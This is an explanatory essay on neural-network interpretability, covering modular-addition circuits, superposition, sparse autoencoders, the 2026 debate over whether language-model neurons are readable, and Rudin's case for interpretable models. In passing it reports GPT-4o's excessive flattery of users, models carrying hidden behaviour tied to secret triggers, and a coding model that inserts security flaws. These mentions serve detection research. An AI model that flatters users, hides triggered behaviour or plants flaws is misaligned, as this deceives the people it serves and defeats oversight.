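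Yip and colleagues argue that the neurons estimate the area under a curve. One way to do this is to fill the space under the curve with thin rectangles and add up their areas. In networks that use the Pizza method, each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total is close to a multiple of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*), the quantity needed to compute the scores. This explanation allowed Yip and colleagues to calculate a limit on the layer's error from its weights, without trying all the inputs.

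He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how neurons work together in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron gives a noisy signal for the right answer, and the noise mostly cancels across neurons because their waves start at evenly spread points. They proved, for an idealised version of the network, that some noise always remains on the answers equal to twice each input. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, those answers are 3 (twice 5) and 1 (twice 4). Their formula gives 2.5 units to the right answer, which is 2, 0.75 each to 3 and 1, and −1 to each of the others.

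They could also explain an odd result. The neurons in their network output zero for any negative sum. When the team replaced this rule with squaring in the finished network, the network still answered every question correctly. When they replaced it with cubing, accuracy fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would achieve on their 23-hour clock. The evenly spread waves cancel everything except the part of the rule that treats positive and negative sums alike, and cubing has no such part.

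Why training produces waves is less settled. According to He and colleagues, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and the one that happens to start strong and well aligned outgrows the others. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports weights closer to square waves than to smooth ones, and finds that their structure appears early. The researchers took networks that scored only 0.40% because their training examples contained so many wrong answers. They extracted the timing of the waves from these networks, built idealised networks from it, and reached 95.8%. In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* still described the question as not fully answered, since showing that waves work doesn't show that training has to find them.

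Researchers can also have the right weights but look at them in the wrong way. Networks that multiply on a 113-hour clock seemed to use nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method than addition networks use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

The seven-hour clock shows why the order matters. The powers of 3 on it, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 is 12, and 12 − 7 = 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition. The network's weights look jumbled in the usual order but reduce to a few clean waves when listed by exponent.

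### From 227,000 weights to trillions

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 12 million times as many weights as the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded. They also knew in advance what their network computed, so they could recognise the angle of *a* + *b* when they found it and check their account against every possible question. Nobody has a formula for the right reply to a chat message, or a complete list of the messages people might send.

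They thought larger models would require automated methods. Language models can now do some of this work, but the small network is a poor test of how well they do it, because its solution has been widely published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that on well-known examples a model may repeat the published explanation without deriving it from the weights. It also finds that a reliable explanation depends on well-designed tests and working code, so proposing an explanation may not be the main difficulty.

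Some of what researchers learned from the small network carries over to other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add pictures of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J and two other language models place numbers on a spiral and add them with something like the Clock, although researchers now dispute whether the Clock exists in small networks.

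In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is addition on a clock of 12. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not add angles on a circle, even though it represents the months in one. It uses the same 28 neurons for other cyclic questions, and their waves repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits ordinary decimal addition, rather than every 12.

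## Can the neurons of large language models be read?

Feucht and colleagues could say what 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons do. Until recently, most researchers thought studying the rest one at a time would be hopeless, because so many neurons seemed to do several unrelated things.

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. If the lender's network had a neuron that responded to both missed payments and self-employment, a rejected applicant could learn that it had been active and still not know which of the two had counted against them.

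### Why researchers trained a second network to read the first

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts over the same neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this when each concept comes up rarely.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a tree. It can use a different pair for each:

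| Concept | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two stored numbers by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the results, and treats a total below zero as absent. A picture of a cat gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and tree, so the network correctly detects only the cat. If the picture contains a cat and a car, the network stores the sum of their rows, (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for tree. The result is still correct, but the signal is weaker. If all three are present, the rows cancel out and the network detects nothing. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but neither number means anything on its own, since a first number of −0.5 could mean a car or a tree.

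If networks store concepts this way, which concepts share a neuron is largely accidental, and researchers would learn little from studying single neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and lists with many non-zero entries. In the example above, the autoencoder would ideally convert two numbers into three, one each for cat, car and tree. Researchers then label the entries of the longer list instead of the neurons.

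Researchers who use sparse autoencoders study an imperfect copy of the model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time replaces the activations at a single point in a language model, the model usually gets as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts and steering models, according to *Methodological disaster zone*.

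Researchers accepted this because neurons seemed even harder to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project used one language model to describe the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

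### The case that the neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and helped find the original evidence for superposition in image models. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that the field had misread this evidence. The essay attributes most of the mess to faulty network designs and weak tools.

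*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes the new reading, in which the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata also takes back a second example from InceptionV1, in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, had thought that the network was storing "car" in this combination so that later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron uses the combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

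Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are probably better evidence than either reinterpretation. In the original InceptionV1, the researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with the design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, the small versions should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

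Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, were less complete and harder to understand when based on neurons than when based on principal components. Principal components are combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in activations as possible. AlexNet predates the design improvements, though, so both results could be right.

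Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons in language models to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows from one use into neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its uses unrelated, having missed how each led to the next during training.

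Cammarata's main figure for language models counts poles rather than neurons. In the loan example, a neuron's activation was zero or more. Neurons in most current language models can also be strongly negative, because each one computes two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after squashing the gate:

activation = up × gate / (1 + e^−gate)

| Gate | Up | Activation |
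| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

A positive gate lets the up value through with its sign unchanged, and a clearly negative gate nearly blocks it. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can occur in different kinds of text and have opposite effects on later layers. Researchers can label these two signs, called poles, separately.

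In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. Cammarata counts such things as related, and admits that the share changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations. This is risky because an imaginative reader can find a connection between almost any two passages after seeing them. A better test of a label is whether it predicts something that the person or agent who wrote it had not yet seen.

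### Tests of whether the labels work

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published such tests by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

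The team first measured how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.00, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This shows that someone explaining a prediction can ignore most of the weak activations without losing much. It doesn't show that anyone can interpret the neurons that remain. Nor does it show that the model could do without the other 92.2%, since a different set of neurons is strongly active for each token. A small rise in loss can also mean a larger drop in ability, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq made this point about sparse autoencoders, and it presumably applies to neurons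 too.

Tigges and colleagues next asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped cases that worked the same way into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

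Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and described each one in ordinary language. A separate model, the judge, used only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because few random passages mention Colorado, so the description "places in the western United States" might score almost as well as "Colorado". A test that required telling Colorado apart from Utah would be harder.

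In a more demanding test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was strongly active. On average, substituting the simulated activations for the real ones undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that the best possible substitute could have undone. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss on a passage from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible substitute would bring it back to 2.00, a 73% recovery would bring it down to 2.027. The descriptions therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions when they are strongly active, but over a quarter is missing, and the test provides little evidence about weak activity.

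Agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This may be the most persuasive result, because nobody could achieve it just by summarising existing texts.

### Judging neurons by their output

Most labels describe what makes a neuron active. On 23 November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published a study of what neurons do once they are active, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers use. A neuron's contribution is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words to see what each neuron was adding.

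One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about password cracking and in text about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", either for the program John the Ripper or for the fourth evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only its inputs, and an automated description based on them did not contain the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. This is a different measurement from Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts at different times without ever adding both at once. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that the model stores facts across many neurons, so changing a few usually doesn't make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally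 stand for things related to the fact, and a researcher can still read them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful in practice. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The researchers also examined models that other teams had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

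Labelling a neuron is only a start, however, for someone who wants to trace a computation from question to answer or predict how the whole model will behave. Much of the argument about Cammarata's essay is between people who have different tasks in mind.

### How many neurons there are to read

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

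In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
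| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a stricter limit for them in absolute terms. That may account for some of the twentyfold increase, but probably not all of it.

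The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, the share needed falls to 12%.

Neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models seem unusually selective, partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard statistical grouping of the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

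The study counted neurons and didn't label them, so it doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job. But the count matters to anyone who hopes to understand an answer by reading what each neuron does, because even if every label were perfect, a complete account of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would involve 286,000 labels.

### Tracing a computation

People rarely need a complete account; they want to know why a model chose one word rather than another, and a much smaller number of neurons can be enough to explain that. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do", even though "managers" is closer to the verb.

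The team used 300 pairs of sentences for each kind of construction to rank the neurons by their influence on this choice, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They set every other neuron to its average activation, so that it carried no information about the particular sentence, and measured how far the model still preferred the right verb. The score is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

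If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 0 with every neuron set to its average and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons working, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the gap disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

Arora and colleagues also found why earlier researchers had been pessimistic about neurons. Those researchers had compared sparse autoencoders with the output of a whole layer, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the activations before this mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. When Arora and colleagues also used a better ranking method, the neuron circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoders.

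Some circuits also have recognisable steps. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, Llama first uses small sets of neurons to identify the state. When Arora and colleagues altered these neurons, the model's answer changed. For this question, researchers can therefore describe what the model did between receiving the question and answering it, as Creel's functional transparency requires. But they had to choose the question first, and for the grammar task they also had to write the sentences.

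A more ambitious aim is to read the connections directly from the weights, like the lines of a program, without running the model on particular examples. One obstacle is that Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons all pass information through a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide, so their output vectors must overlap. Two components can therefore seem strongly connected in the weights even if they are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer model to study these weights, and point out that they could make a computation hard to read even if every component had a perfect label.

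Superposition may therefore occur somewhere other than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained language models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream, and doing it in both places would create too much noise. If that is correct, Cammarata can be right about the neurons even though the connections between them remain hard to follow.

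Labels can also fail when researchers use them to control a model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single list of numbers that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly the list was added to the model's activations. Hewitt also trained two lists that each steered the model towards one task when added separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt searched for these lists deliberately, so ordinary neurons may never behave like this. Even so, testing a label at one strength doesn't guarantee that it holds at another.

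### Predicting the whole model

Sceptics of the essay are mostly thinking of the largest task. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team decoded the adding network, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Christopher Potts, who works on language at Stanford, called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which relays all three reactions from MIT Technology Review, also reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken the claims too far. Cammarata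 calls it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Even if every neuron in the lender's network had a correct label, such as "missed payments" or "rents a flat", the applicant would still have to find out how thousands of neurons combined to produce a refusal. Someone investigating a language model would also want to know how it behaves in situations that nobody has tried.

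Potts's objection predates the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, which provided some evidence beyond intuition. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. But Potts could not yet point to a case in which interpretability research had clearly made a model safer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions, as far as the public knows without examining any circuits. If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the longer term.

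The choice of test passages also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the labels tested on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly in such cases, and labels drawn from ordinary text may be least reliable there. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's tests check predictions of single neurons' activity, so they don't show whether the labels meet this standard.

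Even Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the work on sparse autoencoders, has turned to smaller aims. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents. Lindsey gives urgency as the main reason. The change suggests that the team doesn't expect to reach the older goal soon enough to rely on it, though it isn't an admission that the goal is impossible.

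### Networks designed to be readable

Developers could also build networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, OpenAI published research on small language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow.

One of these models learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the same mark that opened it, single or double. OpenAI's researchers could follow the whole procedure. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. On a set of simple tasks like this one, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

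These networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Larger networks offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. By comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token. A lender that needed only a small network might accept the extra computation, but a company competing to build the best chatbot probably wouldn't.

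### When AI agents do the reading

Ordinary networks are therefore likely to stay in use, and AI agents will have to do most of the reading. Goodfire's agents can write and test descriptions for hundreds of thousands of neurons, which no team of people could do, and the company has published many of the results in an atlas. Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Hardly anyone can read such a program directly, but engineers with good tools can often work out what it does. If this comparison is right, weights have seemed unreadable partly because the available tools were limited.

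Open weights are no longer completely unreadable. A person with the weights and a capable agent can find out roughly what most individual neurons respond to and can trace some of the model's choices. But access to the weights would guarantee understanding only if someone could turn any file of weights into a short and accurate account. An account with 286,000 labels for each token isn't short, and one that loses a quarter of what the model needs from a neuron is only partly accurate.

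Better agents may quickly improve both figures, for example by grouping thousands of neurons under one heading and testing whether the heading predicts what the model does. People would still need a way to check the agents' findings, and some findings are easier to check than others. If an agent told the rejected applicant that a certain neuron responds to their district, an auditor could switch off that neuron, rerun the application and see whether the refusal became an approval. If the agent found no such neuron, the applicant would learn much less, because the network might recognise the district from a combination of neurons that the agent had missed.

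Agents also make access more valuable. They need a model's activations to label its neurons, so outsiders can use them to label neurons in Kimi K3.1 Pro but not in GPT-6 Astra. Sometimes they also need an earlier version of the model. Shone and Dunlap looked for behaviour that other researchers had hidden in models, such as a response to a secret trigger. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the version from before the final training, which helped to expose the hidden behaviour. An investigator could do the same with the coding model that inserts security flaws, but only if its developer had also released the earlier version.

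## Simple accounts against accurate ones

A person or AI agent that decodes part of a network still has to report the findings, which usually means shortening them. A short account of a complicated network is rarely exact, however convincing it sounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is (its plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the process behind the output (its faithfulness).

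An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how a system reached its decision. Suppose the lender trains a second program on thousands of refusal letters that loan officers wrote before the network existed. The program learns to write what a loan officer would have written, perhaps "You have missed too many payments", whether or not that was why the network refused the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge could mistake it for the actual reasoning behind a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

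*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a medical network that was using the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment. "The image contains the word 'portable'" sounds absurd as a reason for a diagnosis, but it would describe the network's behavior more accurately than a sensible paragraph about the patient's lungs.

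People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model just by reading it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps people make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

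A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. Researchers can delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. If the explanation is a rule, they can count how often it gives the same output as the model, a measure called fidelity.

### One sentence or twenty rules

Suppose the lender's network has decided 1,000 applications, approving 700 and refusing 300, and the lender's analysts write two accounts of how it decides. The first is a single sentence: "We refuse people who have missed two or more payments in the past year." The second is a list of twenty rules. The sentence matches the network's decisions on 900 applications, and the list matches them on 980.

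Someone who knew only that the lender approves most people could guess "approve" every time and be right about 700 applications. The sentence raises that to 900. It takes seconds to read and is easy to remember, so it helps people decide whether to apply. The list is right about another 80, but only for readers who apply all twenty rules correctly. Many wouldn't, since even the eight-feature apartment formula confused people. Rozario and Čevora saw some clients prefer to use the simple explanation instead of the model, although the explanation was much less accurate.

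The sentence is less useful to people the lender has refused:

| | Network refuses | Network approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence implies refusal | 240 | 40 |
| Sentence implies approval | 60 | 660 |

The sentence is wrong about 10% of all applications but 20% of refusals, and refused applicants are the people most likely to want a reason. One of those 60 applicants might be a self-employed plumber who has missed one payment. She reads the sentence, expects approval and orders a new van. The network refuses her, and the sentence gives her nothing to correct or dispute. A clerk who assumes the sentence explains every refusal may wrongly tell her that she missed two payments.

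If the list predicts all but 12 of the 300 refusals, the plumber has a good chance of finding the rule that matches her case. It might be rule 14, which predicts refusal for people who have missed one payment and became self-employed within the past year.

Fidelity also compares decisions rather than reasons, so some of the 240 matches may be misleading. Suppose 50 of those people live in a district whose residents the network refuses whatever their payment record. The sentence predicts their refusals correctly but gives the wrong reason. It also fails to predict the other 60 refusals, so 110 of the 300 refused applicants do not get a correct explanation from it, although the lender can truthfully advertise 90% agreement.

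The sentence is a narrative explanation, and it is short because of what it leaves out:

- Minor causes: income, loan size and time in a job may each have a small effect, but together they can outweigh a missed payment.
- Interactions between causes: one missed payment may be harmless for an employee and decisive for someone newly self-employed.
- Exceptions: the 40 people whom the network approved despite two missed payments may be long-standing customers.
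- Uncertainty: if the network produces a risk score and the lender refuses everyone above 0.5, the sentence is the same for a score of 0.51 as for 0.99. It also gives no hint of how sure the analysts are that they have described the network correctly.

The most serious problem with simple accounts may be that they leave out exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in these cases.

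### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that people should stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions and change the model instead. Rudin's black boxes include both secret models and overly complicated ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box.
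2. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong in some cases.
3. If people can't tell which cases those are, they can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box.
4. Decisions that deeply affect people's lives require a model that people can trust.
5. For most such decisions, it is possible to build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.

Therefore, people should use interpretable models for these decisions.

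People still make this argument. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's version: if the explanations are always right, the system is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

Rudin's main example of a misleading explanation is about COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that used race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS depended on race, just as the lender's sentence could not show that the network was using the district.

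Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

One reply is that scientists also simplify. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A weather forecast that is wrong one day in ten is still useful, so a simple account that is sometimes wrong isn't necessarily untrustworthy. How much an error rate matters depends on the use. A bank estimating next year's refusals can tolerate a rule that is wrong about 10% of applications because many of the errors cancel out, which doesn't help the plumber, who has only one application.

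An account can also be partial without being false, as a true counterfactual explanation is. Rudin's first two premises apply only to explanations meant to reproduce all of a model's decisions. Rudin still considers counterfactual explanations insufficient, partly because the smallest change that would alter a decision may differ from person to person. They are also of little use to someone who has to combine the model's output with information the model never received, such as a judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious.

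These replies show that explanations of black boxes can be useful, but not that anyone needs the black box. The twenty-rule list supports Rudin's point. It disagrees with the network on only 20 applications, and on each of those, one of the two is right about whether the applicant would repay. The network can therefore be right about at most 20 more applicants than the list, or 2% of the total. The lender could use the list to make its decisions instead. The list would then be a perfectly faithful account of how the lender decides, and the plumber could rely on rule 14.

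### What interpretable models cost

Whether the lender should do so depends mostly on how much accuracy it would lose. According to Rudin, when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as age or income, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once someone has prepared the data properly. The best-known example is a model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years:

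1. Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person and was about as accurate as the rules on the same data. Staff also have more chances to make mistakes on a longer form. If they enter 1% of the answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

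In another of Rudin's projects, which predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained more by using an interpretable model to find and correct problems in the data.

Simplicity and accuracy are harder to combine for images. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains there, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago. For language, no handwritten list of rules comes close to matching a modern chatbot, and OpenAI's more readable networks needed far more computing power than ordinary ones.

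Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 or earlier and come largely from Rudin's own field, so they don't show how a simple model would compare with the best methods of 2026. But they reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who chooses a complex model when a simple one is available. A lender with a table of incomes and missed payments has little excuse for not trying a simple model first. This doesn't apply to a company that builds chatbots, because it has no simple model to try.

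A claim that part of a model is interpretable also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers had treated attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others, as interpretable by design. Later work cast doubt on whether attention faithfully reflects how the model reaches its outputs.

Cost is one obstacle, but Kayser-Bril thinks companies also prefer black boxes because nobody will pay for a model made up of a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin considers two rules to counter this. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

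*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a still stricter version, in which the organisation would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That would probably rule out nearly all black boxes in high-stakes decisions, because it is very hard to prove that nobody could build such a model. The reporting rule would be much easier to meet and would at least show what the lender gains from its network.

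### When several explanations fit one network

When people do use a network, explanations of it should be as faithful as possible, which seems to assume that there is one true account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. It uses networks small enough that the possible explanations can be listed.

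Their main example has two inputs and two inner layers of three neurons each. It computes a function called XOR, which works like a staircase light with two switches: the light is on when exactly one switch is up. There is more than one way to work this out. A person could check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Or they could check whether only the first is up, or only the second. The two methods always agree on the answer, but their intermediate steps differ:

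| Switches | At least one up? | Both up? | Only the first up? | Only the second up? | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down, down | No | No | No | No | Off |
| Down, up | Yes | No | No | Yes | On |
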